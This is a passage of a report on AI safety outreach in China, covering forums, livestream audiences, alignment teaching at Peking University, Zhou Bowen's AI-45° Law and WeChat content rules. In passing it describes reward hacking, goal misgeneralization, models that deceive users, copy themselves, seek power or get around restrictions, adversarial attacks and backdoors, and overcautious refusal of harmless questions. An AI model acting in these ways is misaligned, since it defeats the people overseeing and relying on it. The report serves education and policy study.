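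A year later, Concordia AI held the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum at the WAIC where Xi Jinping gave the keynote address. Besides Bengio and Zhou, the speakers included Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology. According to Concordia AI, their subjects included recursive self-improvement, global governance, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that he was hearing more in China about cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure.

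Between 2023 and 2026 "alignment" disappeared from the titles of Concordia AI's main forums, and "governance" appeared in only some of them. The guests also changed, from mostly researchers at the Beijing forum to a mix that included officials, lawyers and diplomats at the Shanghai ones. That mix suits WAIC, a government-backed event, but a computer science student looking for a research problem would probably have got more from Olah or Tegmark in 2023 than from a panel on the UN.

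Attendance at Concordia AI's Shanghai forums is also unknown. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts 1,568 experts at the whole conference, 432 of them foreign speakers. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) gives a better idea of the size of a single session, reporting more than 300 people at a forum on AI governance on 18 July. Concordia AI's forum may have been about as large, but it competed with many others for attendees. In 2025, Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance among WAIC's more than 100 smaller forums, up from 15 in 2024.

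### What five million viewers could mean

In June 2026, BAAI reported more than 10,000 people on site and more than 5 million online viewers for its entire conference. This is the only large online figure for any of these events, and BAAI did not define "viewer" or divide the total between sessions. Huanqiu's report on the close of the conference gives only the on-site figure.

An organizer who reports 5 million viewers could be counting the number of times people opened a stream, the number of different accounts that did so, or the sum of the figures from every platform that carried the conference. The sum would count someone who starts watching on Weibo and continues on WeChat Channels as two viewers. The reported figure may also include people who opened a recording days later. It is probably not the number watching at the same moment, which is usually far lower and which organizers have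 less reason to advertise.

At the 2026 conference, viewers could send an AI agent, a "digital double", to follow sessions in parallel with them. BAAI has not said whether it counts these agents as viewers.

Suppose the 5 million is the number of times people opened any of the conference's streams. The table shows how to get from that figure to the audience of one safety session. Only the top row comes from BAAI. The other numbers, including the 20 forums, are made up for this example, so neither column estimates the real audience.

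| Step | Generous assumptions | Cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Openings for the whole conference | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| After removing the opening ceremony's share | 20% removed: 4,000,000 | 60% removed: 2,000,000 |
| Average for each of 20 forums | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Openings for the safety session | Twice the average: 400,000 | Half the average: 50,000 |
| Different people | 1.25 openings each: 320,000 | 2 openings each: 25,000 |
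| People who stayed at least ten minutes | Half: 160,000 | One in five: 5,000 |

BAAI's total is about 31 times the final number in the generous column and 1,000 times the one in the cautious column. None of the assumptions is outlandish. Most of the gap between the columns comes from multiplying small differences in the assumptions. Better guesses would not fix this, because only the organizers and the platforms have the data.

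On-site attendance allows a rough check. The conference's online viewer figure was about 500 times its on-site attendance. At the same ratio, the stream of a session with 300 people in the room would have had 150,000 openings, which is between the figures in the two columns. But the ratio may be quite different for a specialist session, and the estimate still counts openings, not people.

The safety session's share is probably the hardest assumption to get right, because it depends so much on who is speaking. In 2023 Altman was on the safety programme, so that forum may have been among the most popular at the conference. In 2026 the best-known foreign guests, Diffie and Barto, spoke at the opening ceremony, and a safety session without a well-known speaker would have had to compete with robots for viewers.

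Livestream figures can also undercount viewers. If a professor shows the stream to 30 students on one screen, the platform counts one viewer. Clips that other accounts post later may reach people the organizers don't count. These effects are unlikely to make up for a factor of 31, but they could matter a lot for a small session with the right audience.

Even the 5,000 people in the cautious column would be more than 16 times the capacity of a room for 300, which is very good for a technical subject. BAAI could replace this guesswork by publishing each session's peak number of simultaneous viewers and average viewing time.

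### What a livestream can do that an article cannot

The obvious advantage of a forum is its famous speakers. AI Era can summarize an essay by Dario Amodei without his help, but people will set aside a Saturday morning to hear Altman himself. The organizers of the 2023 forum used this well, scheduling Altman first and Hinton last, with about seven hours of less famous speakers between them. The number of viewers who stayed for those hours is unknown. Many of Altman's viewers were presumably more interested in OpenAI than in alignment and left after his session.

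A speaker can also answer questions. Altman took some after his speech, and said that making AI safe would need input from many countries and that he looked forward to Chinese and American researchers working together. The answer was polite, but a Chinese student wondering whether the field has a place for them might want to hear it from the head of OpenAI. The published accounts don't make clear whether anyone watching at home got to ask a question. Viewers of a WeChat Channels stream can type comments while it runs, but a moderator has to read them out, and a guest like Altman has very little time.

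Hearing someone speak can be more persuasive than reading a summary. Hinton told the Beijing audience that he was "just nervous", because he knew of no case in which something much less intelligent controlled something much more intelligent. A reader can think of objections to this argument by analogy, but it is more unsettling to hear it from one of the most important figures in the history of neural networks, speaking without much of a plan.

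A full day of talks is too long for most people, but an organizer can cut the recording into single speeches, as Concordia AI did in 2024, or into clips of a minute or two for Channels. Zhang Ya-Qin's 10% figure would work well as a clip, and the panel's agreement that current alignment methods are inadequate would work even better. But clips, like articles, lose context. Someone could post Hinton saying that he can't see how to prevent AI from deceiving people and omit his appeal to young researchers a little later, which would make a request for help sound like a prediction of disaster.

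A recording also lets people check what a speaker said. Synced's English write-up of the 2023 forum has Altman calling for "API governance" and "API safety", when he was almost certainly talking about AGI (artificial general intelligence). It also quotes Hinton as saying that bad actors will use AI for "manipulating electrodes", when he must have said "electorates". Both look like transcription errors, and they could mislead a reader who knows little about the subject.

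But experts may be more guarded when they know that anyone can share clips of what they say. During WAIC 2025, Concordia AI and several universities and research institutes held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. They did not stream it, and they held it under Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The workshop may have had the frankest conversations of the week, but students could not watch them.

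## Lectures, courses and explainer videos by researchers

The best-documented teaching on AI alignment in China comes from Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University, which offers beginners a survey of the field, a course and free software.

### A survey for beginners

The group published its survey, *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), in October 2023. Its co-authors included researchers at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and other universities, and Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse. *AI Alignment* describes itself as "comprehensive yet beginner-friendly". The main text is nearly 60 pages long, and a companion website has tutorials, blog posts and collections of papers.

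They start with how training goes wrong. In *reward hacking*, a system gets a high score without doing what people wanted, because the score only approximates their wishes. In *goal misgeneralization*, the score is fine but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers saw this in a video game called CoinRun, where an agent learned to reach a coin at the end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end anyway.

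The survey's main scheme is a cycle with two halves, *forward alignment* (前向对齐) and *backward alignment* (后向对齐):

1. Developers decide what they require of a system, in which settings, and how to measure it.
2. In forward alignment, they train the system on feedback about its behaviour and try to make the result hold up in situations unlike those in training.
3. In backward alignment, they test the system, attack it on purpose and look inside it. Companies, governments and outside auditors also make rules for its use.
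4. The findings change the requirements, and the next round of training begins.

Ji and colleagues also name four objectives, which they abbreviate as RICE.

| Objective | Chinese term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 鲁棒性 | The system works as intended in unfamiliar situations and under attack |
| Interpretability | 可解释性 | People can understand its real reasoning |
| Controllability | 可控性 | People can direct it and step in when necessary |
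| Ethicality | 道德性 | It respects moral standards and the values of society |

This scheme works well for teaching because students can ask which objectives any given method serves. In the survey's chart, reinforcement learning from human feedback mainly serves controllability and ethicality, helps somewhat with robustness and does nothing for interpretability. A model can therefore learn to give answers people like while nobody knows how it produces them. The chart is less useful on governance, where every approach has the top rating for all four objectives.

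Ji and colleagues admit that alignment has no universally accepted definition. Students who go on to read English-language work will often find it divided instead into *outer* alignment (whether the task given to the system matches its designers' wishes) and *inner* alignment (whether the system really pursues that task). Ji and colleagues think their own scheme is clearer because each part corresponds to something researchers do.

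Students who prefer Chinese can read a shorter version, *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). Four of the original authors cut the material to 21 pages for a national conference on computational linguistics in Taiyuan. The abstract quotes the 2023 statement by AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The licence lets anyone repost or adapt the text with credit, so it would be easy to turn into WeChat articles.

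"Beginner-friendly" here means friendly to people who are new to alignment but already know some machine learning. The Chinese version explains training from human feedback with a formula whose core is:

reward(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is a question and y is an answer. The reward is an estimate of how much people would like the answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this stage of training. Training raises the average of the whole expression. The second part penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could exploit mistakes in the reward estimate. A computer science student can follow this in a few minutes, but most people who read about AI on WeChat could not.

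It is not publicly known how many people have read either version. PKU-Alignment's *AlignmentSurvey* (2023), a code page for the survey, had 133 stars (the site's equivalent of bookmarks) in May 2025. This is weak evidence of readership because the page links visitors to the website instead, and the group had not updated it since the day after it was created.

### From reading to practice

Yang Yaodong also teaches the subject for credit. Zhu Yixin's *Teaching* lists an autumn course called "Large Language Models and Alignment", which Zhu and Yang teach to advanced undergraduates and graduate students. Tsinghua also lists the course, so students at two of the country's most selective universities can take it. The short description mentions theory, algorithms, hardware and accelerated computing, but not how many weeks deal with alignment. There is no public enrolment figure.

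Yang also gave a one-hour evening talk at a Hong Kong university, *Safe and Value Alignment Towards Large AI Models* (2024). Yang planned to ask whether language models can truly be aligned, whether training from human feedback reliably settles on a stable result, and whether alignment makes models safer. These are good questions for students, who need to know that the field still has basic problems to solve. In *Alignment Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Yang also recorded a demonstration for a tutorial at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It is unclear whether Yang's lectures at Peking University are online.

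Students can experiment with OmniSafe, the group's toolkit with guides for beginners. According to Concordia AI, it provides algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error while staying within set limits.

Beaver, the group's safety-trained language model, is easier to explain to everyone else. *国内首个可复现的RLHF基准,北大团队开源 PKU-Beaver(2)* (2023), an article by the account 机器之心 (Synced), compares its answers with those of Alpaca. In one example, a user has stolen a necklace and wants to avoid the police. Alpaca recommends getting rid of the necklace, changing one's appearance and moving somewhere new. The article reports that Beaver gives safer answers without flatly refusing to respond. Part of the evidence comes from using OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, so it depends on that model's standard of safety. Still, the necklace example shows readers with no technical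 background what alignment training is for. An electronics website reposted the article, so it reached some engineers who were not looking for AI safety.

Other researchers use the group's data heavily. On Hugging Face, a sharing site, PKU-Alignment lists 51 models, and its main safety dataset, with 83,400 entries, has about 157,000 downloads. Three related datasets have 705, 40 and 21. Most of the 157,000 downloads were probably automatic, since a program may fetch the data again each time it runs, and even a dataset that becomes a standard tool may not teach many people anything.

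### The 45-degree line

*Large Language Model Alignment* (Xiong, 2023), a Chinese-language survey from Tianjin University, argued that language models were gaining 智 (intelligence) quickly, while research on giving them 善 (goodness) lagged behind. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory turned the same complaint into a picture at WAIC in July 2024. His picture is much simpler than the survey and is the best-known Chinese explanation of AI safety.

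The picture is the graph behind Zhou's AI-45° Law, with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. The ideal line has a slope of one, so each gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety.

Suppose a laboratory scores its model on both from 0 to 100. All the scores here are invented.

| | Capability | Safety | Slope since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 | |
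| After one year | 70 | 50 | 10 ÷ 30, or about 0.33 |
| After two years | 80 | 80 | 30 ÷ 10, or 3 |

In the first year the model follows a line of only about 18 degrees and ends up 20 points below where it should be. To close that gap by the end of the second year, the laboratory has to improve safety three times as fast as capability. Slowing capability work could make this easier, but the graph doesn't show which approach the laboratory should take.

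The 45° line works well as a public explanation because most people drew such lines at school and can draw this one for someone else. It also makes the speaker sound like a supporter of technology who wants it to develop evenly. Xinmin Evening News, a Shanghai newspaper for general readers, put the "45° balance law" in the headline for Zhou's 4 July talk on its page of WAIC speeches, *以善治促善智* (2024).

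The laboratory published a fuller version that December, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety low, for "red lines" such as AI systems that copy themselves, seek power or help people build weapons. A "yellow line" gives early warning. Models below it need only basic tests, and more capable ones need stricter checks. Zhou, a co-author, still listed the paper on a Tsinghua web page in August 2026.

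The paper's second image is a ladder with three layers of safety methods. The lowest layer trains a model on examples of good answers. The middle layer lets people inspect and correct the model's reasoning. The highest layer has the model evaluate what would have happened if it had chosen differently. The ladder gives researchers more guidance than the line on what to work on, but it is harder to remember.

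Yang and colleagues set out the law without giving a unit for either axis, which is a serious gap because the angle depends on the units. If a model's exam score rises from 90 to 95 while its safety score rises from 80 to 90, safety has improved twice as fast and the slope is 2. But the same model may now complete tasks four times as long as before, and on that measure capability is far ahead. A company could choose whichever measure made it look responsible. Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which scores models on both capability and safety, makes such a graph possible, but nobody has shown that ten points on one scale are equivalent to ten on the other.

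A model could protect personal data very well and still help someone make a biological weapon, but a single safety score that averaged the two would place it near the line.

The starting point also matters. If the laboratory in the table had raised both scores by ten in the second year, it would have moved at exactly 45 degrees and reached 80 for capability and 60 for safety, with safety still 20 points behind capability. "Improve both at the same rate" is therefore a weaker requirement than "get back to the line", though a listener could easily take them to mean the same thing.

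Yang and colleagues also allow some departure from the line "within a defined range" but don't define the range when they introduce the law. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes a limit on time instead. It accepts short-term fluctuations but says development should not stay below the line for long, or above it, because staying above would hold back industry. The warning about staying above the line makes more sense for a chatbot so cautious that it refuses harmless questions, though it will sound odd to people who worry about loss of control.

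The line can still be useful for teaching because it shows people that there is a gap and which side is behind. But a regulator can't use it to judge whether a particular model is safe enough, and calling it a "law" may make some listeners think that a regulator can.

### Students and talks at Shanghai AI Laboratory

Some students at the laboratory learn about safety by trying to make models fail. Xinhua Silk Road describes students from Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tongji universities testing well-known language models with trick questions. One question is about the geography of the "Azkaban Desert" in central Africa, which does not exist (Azkaban is the prison in the Harry Potter books). Another is whether a woman in her third month of pregnancy can take a common allergy drug. Algorithms search for and rewrite the questions, and specialists from several fields refine them. The models failed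 to spot the false information and the risks, which worried the students.

This is probably better preparation for research than a lecture, because the students see the failures for themselves. The article doesn't say how many students there are, how long they stay or whether the work counts towards a degree. It also reports that the laboratory has given safety training to more than 200 important companies in Shanghai. It doesn't make clear what the employees learned or how many took part, which could be a few hundred or many thousands.

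The laboratory's researchers also speak in series run by others. Liu Dongrui, who works on trustworthy AI at the laboratory, gave a Chinese-language talk, *Challenges in AI Safety*, as number 123 in the online series NICE AI Talk. A doctoral student in Hong Kong hosted the session. According to the talk's summary, the usual way of making models safe, training from human feedback, teaches a model to refuse sensitive questions but leaves the sensitive knowledge inside it, where an attacker may still get at it. Liu planned to present work on "intrinsic safety", which aims to change what happens inside the model.

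The sign-up page lists three registered attendees, though others could watch the livestream without registering. The stream was on YouTube, so the talk was probably easier to watch for Chinese speakers abroad than for a student in Shanghai.

### Short courses and reading groups

Tsinghua University's *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025) announced a short course at BIMSA, a mathematics institute in Beijing, from 16 to 25 April 2025. It was scheduled for Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays from 9:50 to 12:15, a total of five sessions and about 12 hours. The notice included a Zoom number and password, so people could join from anywhere.

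BIMSA's course *Safety of Large Language Models* was for graduate students and professionals who already knew machine learning. According to the course description, it began with two lectures on how language models work and how developers train them. It then turned to hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, and adversarial attacks, in which someone words a request so that the model misbehaves. The description also lists recent work on alignment but does not mention loss of control. Like the Chinese word *anquan*, "safety" in a course title has a broad meaning. Attendance figures for the course are not public.

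A reading group takes less work to organize than a course. 集智俱乐部, a Beijing science community known in English as Swarma Club, runs groups on complex systems and AI and recruits for them through WeChat. One that began in July 2025 met online for two hours every Tuesday evening for about eight weeks. Members paid a fee, joined a group chat and could watch recordings afterwards. 集智俱乐部 reported that a group on AI and complexity had more than 100 members by its opening evening, which had six talks over about three hours.

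Neither of these groups was about safety, and it is unclear whether the club has run one on large-model safety and alignment. But its experience suggests that about 100 people in China will pay or give up their evenings to study a demanding AI subject. An alignment group with eight two-hour meetings would have 16 hours, four more than the BIMSA course.

Short explainer videos are the hardest format to trace. Some researchers may well have posted them on WeChat Channels or on Bilibili, a video site popular with young people, but there are no reliable public figures for how many exist or how many people watch them.

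### What each format can teach

A two-minute video could, for example, show the question about the stolen necklace, Alpaca's helpful advice to the thief and Beaver's better answer. Viewers would learn that developers can change a model's behaviour with extra training, and that some people do this for a living. The 45-degree line would also fit into two minutes, but there would be no time for obvious follow-up questions, such as why the developers didn't simply tell Alpaca not to help criminals.

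A one-hour lecture can explain how people compare answers, how a second model learns to predict their choices, and why the first model might learn to get high scores from the second without becoming safe. There would also be time for Liu's objection that the dangerous knowledge is still there, and for an audience question about how to measure safety on Zhou's graph. The students would leave with a fair idea of the problem but no experience of working on it.

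In a course lasting several weeks, students can train a small model, attack it, and discover that their fix for one kind of harmful answer has made it refuse harmless questions. They can also have someone correct their mistakes. A course can cover subjects that a lecture has to leave out. BlueDot Impact's English-language course, for example, has separate units on supervising very capable models, looking inside them and contributing to the field. Students who dislike this kind of work can also find that out before starting a doctorate.

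Longer formats reach far fewer people. If 100,000 people watched a two-minute video to the end, they would spend a total of about 3,300 hours on the subject, while 30 students on a 12-hour course would spend 360. The video's total is about nine times as large, but each viewer gets only two minutes of teaching.

A student at a provincial university can already read the Chinese survey, use the website and install OmniSafe without permission. Finding someone to discuss the work with is harder, because the Peking University course appears to be open only to students there and at Tsinghua. An online alignment reading group, with a researcher at some of the meetings, would be a cheap way to help.

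## What can be said, and how the message is framed

Anyone who runs a WeChat public account, for example to recruit for an alignment reading group, has legal duties. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, sets out most of them in its *Administrative Provisions on the Information Services Provided Through Official Accounts* (2021). The provisions don't mention AI, and they apply to a laboratory's account explaining alignment in much the same way as to accounts on other subjects.

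### The rules for public accounts

WeChat must verify each account owner's identity using a phone number, an identity card number or an organization's registration code (Article 8). Owners of accounts on economics, education, medicine or law must also prove their professional qualifications (Article 9). AI is not on that list, though an account that mainly offers courses might count as education.

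Article 18 of the 2021 provisions forbids anyone without a licence to gather, edit or release news, but the provisions don't define news. The earlier *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), translated by DigiChina, cover reports and commentary on politics, economics, military affairs, diplomacy and other public affairs. By that standard, an explanation of reward hacking is clearly not news. A commentary on AI talks between Washington and Beijing probably is, and an article about a company that delays a model for safety reasons could be either.

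Account owners must also review their content at every stage, from the choice of topic to readers' comments (Article 16). If something illegal gets through, WeChat must respond by warning the owner, restricting the account's functions, stopping it from publishing, closing it or banning the owner from registering again. It must also report the case to the authorities (Article 19), who can punish both the owner and the platform (Article 21). Tencent therefore has good reason to remove too much, because it loses little when a harmless article disappears.

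The regulator enforces these rules in campaigns. In spring 2023 it ordered platforms to punish accounts that broke the law or spread rumours, and by 22 May the platforms had closed more than 66,600 accounts, according to China Daily's *Self media accounts rule announced*. In May 2026 the regulator announced penalties for more than 98,000 accounts, mainly for publishing news and information without sources, as Li (2026) reported in *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing*. "Self-media" (自媒体) means accounts that don't belong to institutions, so it is unclear how far these campaigns affect an organization like Concordia AI.

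A smaller campaign in July is more relevant to AI safety. Platforms acted against 3,704 accounts for posts on current affairs that didn't properly identify their sources, according to Xinhua's *网信部门严管“自媒体”未规范标注信息来源行为* (2026). The regulator treated vague labels such as "foreign media reports" (外媒消息) as a deliberate way to avoid review. The accounts it named were on Douyin, Kuaishou, Weibo and Bilibili, and none was obviously about AI. But much AI safety news comes from abroad, so a writer who reports that "foreign media say an AI broke out of its test" would be wise to name the company and its report.

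### State orders, moderation and self-censorship

Public documents occasionally show how a state order leads to a platform rule. In June 2026 the regulator published *关于开展“清朗·整治账号名称信息乱象”专项行动的通知* (2026), an order starting a three-month campaign against misleading account names and false professional titles, with penalties ranging from forced correction to account closure. On 4 December WeChat cited this order when it announced stricter checks from 10 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *微信：12月10日起将加强“自媒体”账号信息注册、修改的核验管理* (2026). WeChat will verify job titles and honours, and examine more closely any profile details meant to draw users elsewhere. Both checks could affect a doctoral student who runs an account as an "AI safety expert" and lists a reading group's contact details in the profile.

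It is much harder to establish why a single article is missing a paragraph, or is missing altogether.

| Who made the cut | What an outsider might notice | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Articles on one subject disappear from several platforms at about the same time, or a platform cites an order | Each platform reacted to the same news by itself |
| WeChat | An article appears and then vanishes from WeChat but stays up elsewhere | The author deleted it, someone complained about copyright, or officials contacted only Tencent |
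| The author or editor | A translation is shorter than the original, or the author admits to holding back | The editor needed to save space or found the passage dull |

The account owner usually knows more. Article 20 requires platforms to offer appeals and answer them within a set time, so an owner who appeals has some correspondence to show. Someone could also test WeChat's filters by submitting an article with and without one paragraph. If WeChat repeatedly blocked only the version with the paragraph, self-censorship couldn't be the explanation. The test would not show whether Tencent had chosen the forbidden words itself or received them from the state. It would also put real people at risk, since every account has a verified owner.

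In practice the three overlap. Article 16 makes self-review a legal duty. *Curbs put on influencers' behaviors* (Xu, 2026) reports that the regulator issued a list of 13 forbidden behaviours around the start of 2026, partly to encourage influencers to regulate themselves. An editor who removes a paragraph about the Party, as several did in the translations Duff studied, may have received no instruction but knows what could happen to the account.

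### AI risk as an official subject

Xi Jinping's keynote at WAIC on 17 July 2026 made AI risk about as respectable as any topic in Chinese public life. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve. The Chinese transcript, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), uses 失控 there, the usual Chinese term for loss of control in AI safety.

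Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and was not asking anyone to slow down. Two days later, Xinhua's commentary *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) said that making AI safe, reliable and controllable did not mean putting it in shackles.

Two more official documents followed in September. On the 13th Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the internet regulator's magazine. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reported it that evening, and a finance site gave a longer summary in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). Chen named six risks, in this order:

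1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to threaten political security.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and more automatic. Chen cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of this.
3. Foreign spies collect more data, and Chinese users leak it by putting sensitive material into foreign AI products.
4. "Relevant countries" use export restrictions and their lead in technology to hold others back.
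5. Opaque algorithms and automatic decisions outrun the law.
6. AI changes how wars are fought.

None of the six is loss of control in the sense alignment researchers use. The closest is about open-source agent tools, whose flaws can let an outsider take over the user's device. Catherine Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that the essay doesn't mention human extinction.

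The next day a national standards committee released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework at the opening of the state's cybersecurity week. Its guiding principle, to strengthen risk awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable, is the heading of Xi's second point in July, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) from 网信中国, the regulator's WeChat account. The announcement doesn't mention loss of control, although Sheehan and Singer found growing concern about it in the framework's previous version.

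Also on 14 September, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper good global governance of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) interpreted the Chinese position as a refusal to slow down. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) described Guo's statement as a response to an essay in which Dario Amodei presented AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. Guo may have objected to that framing at least as much as to any proposed delay. Either way, a Chinese publisher that ran a favourable article on Amodei's proposals that week would have contradicted the foreign ministry.

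### What outreach can say

An organization such as Concordia AI can open with a quotation from Xi and explain loss of control in plain terms. It can describe experiments in which a model deceives its users or gets around a restriction, provided it names its sources. Ending with research problems that readers could work on would probably help. The regulator's general rules for online content, *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019), are meant to spread "positive energy" (正能量) as well as to deal with illegal material, and Xi used the same phrase about AI in July. An appeal for more researchers fits that language better than a warning that extinction is near, and is more useful to students.

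Testing is an even easier subject. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, Li Yangchun of a state research institute describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside organizations verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under the regulator, says China urgently needs more regular testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. A safety organization could turn Wang's list into a series of articles, each with an exercise for students.

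International cooperation is an equally safe topic, since Xi called AI development a "symphony" and wanted a larger role for the United Nations. A report on Bengio's talk at a Shanghai forum therefore fits official policy, even if Bengio is more worried than the officials.

Official statements and account rules suggest that three other subjects are risky, but no public record shows which AI safety articles WeChat has removed or why.

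A general pause in AI development is hard to reconcile with the image of AI as a horse that runs fast, but writers can still argue for stopping a particular system. 央视新闻 reports that the new framework requires companies to build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. An article could say that a developer should withdraw a model that copies itself without permission, and explain what tests the model would have to pass before release. If every advanced model failed those tests, the result would be much the same as a pause, but it might be better for the writer not to mention this.

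The clearest limit is on criticism of the Party. English-language writers on AI risk often ask whether a government could use AI to make its own power permanent. A writer on WeChat can discuss this question in the abstract, or ask it about companies instead, but can't use the Party as an example, even though it is the most relevant one for Chinese readers.

The limits on discussing US-China rivalry apply less evenly. Chen's fourth risk is a complaint about American technology controls, and Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept", so Chinese writers can criticize US policy freely. Presenting the American case sympathetically is riskier, as is suggesting that China's own race for better AI makes an accident more likely. Concordia AI has another reason to be cautious, because its forums depend on guests from both countries.

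### A researcher who stopped mid-thought

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, showed how a writer deals with these limits in a personal WeChat post that went viral in September 2026. Irene Zhang translated parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (ChinaTalk, 2026). Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips, and expected AI to match him at this within six months to a year. He kept going because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, a situation he called a "cruel arms race".

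Liu thought AI could lead to one of two societies. In one, a few technology companies would control most resources and the best AI, while everyone else would have only weak versions. The other would be communism, with much greater production and better lives for all. He cut short his description of the communist future, saying "I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise".

So Liu stopped partway through the hopeful passage and left the frightening one intact. He was in favour of communism, which is the Party's official long-term goal, but describing when and how it will arrive is the Party's role rather than a private blogger's. He may also have been partly joking. Either way, he censored himself, and the post as Zhang quotes it contains no sign that WeChat had objected to anything. The filters might well have allowed the passage, since they allowed his remark about the censors, and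 the post was still online on 18 September, five days after he published it. DeepSeek had neither supported the post nor asked him to take it down.

Liu showed little caution in the rest of the post, comparing Anthropic's possible control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. State-owned Yicai and other outlets covered the post sympathetically. This is good evidence that a Chinese engineer can write publicly about superhuman AI, lost jobs and a destructive race, at least when he blames American companies. It doesn't show what would have happened if Liu had named DeepSeek as part of the problem.

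His readers' reactions also point to a difficulty for outreach unrelated to censorship. Many commenters supported him, and some dismissed Amodei's warnings about major risks as alarmism. If Chinese engineers come to see AI risk as an American excuse for holding China back, a safety organization may not persuade them about loss of control even if it can publish freely on the subject.

### An audience or a narrower subject

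Official backing should make that suspicion easier to answer, because a warning from Xi is hard to dismiss as American propaganda. It also brings more publicity than any safety organization could pay for. Wei Ping's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* (2026), a commentary on the September cybersecurity week, describes a campus day, a job fair and a national student competition. Over 100 Chinese universities have cybersecurity schools. On 1 December, the *People's Daily* ran an essay based on Xi's phrase about control, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026).

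However, people who attend such events may learn about a different danger. In a *Guangming Daily* commentary on the same week, *人工智能时代更应绷紧网络安全之弦* (2026), Li Zhengwei called for vigilance against "extreme loss-of-control risks" (极端失控风险) from AI agents, meaning agents that criminals misuse to break into systems. This is a serious danger, but even if a student solved it completely, an agent could still pursue the wrong goal without any criminal's help. Colville's warning about *anquan*, for China Media Project, now also applies to 失控 ("loss of control").

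The evidence that the subject has narrowed is stronger than the evidence that official backing created its audience. Altman and Hinton drew a full hall in Beijing three years before Xi's speech, and "AI 2027" also found many readers on commercial sites before the speech. No public figures show whether articles on loss of control gained readers after July 2026. Account owners could compare their read counts from before and after, but the argument over Amodei's essay in September would make the result hard to interpret.

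Support from China's top leaders probably matters more to people who approve events than to people who read articles. If a university administrator hesitates over a lecture on AI systems that escape human control, the lecturer can simply point to Xi's speech.

The narrowing also affects some students much more than others. Those who want to study when governments should halt AI development, or how governments might abuse it, will find much of the subject missing on WeChat and may not realize it. A student interested in deception in language models can read about it, run experiments and publish the results without coming near a political limit.

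The limits can also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese AI policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong China's leaders think the country's technology and economy are. If those leaders came to believe that China was falling behind, an article about withdrawing unsafe models could become harder to publish, even if the rules for public accounts stayed the same.

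## Whether the audience becomes researchers

Outreach can inform the public without producing researchers. To build the field, it has to reach a student through an article or livestream who then becomes interested in AI safety, learns the technical material, finds a supervisor or a job, and publishes research. The student must also be someone who would not have done this without the outreach. There is some evidence from China for every step, but each piece of evidence concerns different people.

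| Step | Evidence from China | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Duff's estimate in AI Frontiers that Chinese coverage of "AI 2027" probably had over a million readers | How many of them were students |
| Interest | More than 100 people joined a Swarma Club reading group on AI and complexity | Whether as many would join one on alignment |
| Training | Peking University runs an alignment course, and students test models at Shanghai AI Laboratory | Why they signed up, and what they did next |
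| Supervisor or job | Concordia AI's count of research groups | How many new people the groups can take |
| Published work | Concordia AI's count of papers | Whether the authors had ever seen any outreach |

Surveys of participants, alumni lists and students' own accounts could connect these steps, though each has a weakness. A survey on the last day of a course measures enthusiasm, which may fade by the time participants next apply for jobs. An alumni list shows where people went, but a student who chooses an alignment course at Tsinghua may already have planned to go into safety research. Personal accounts can explain how someone changed direction, but organizers prefer to publish the inspiring ones.

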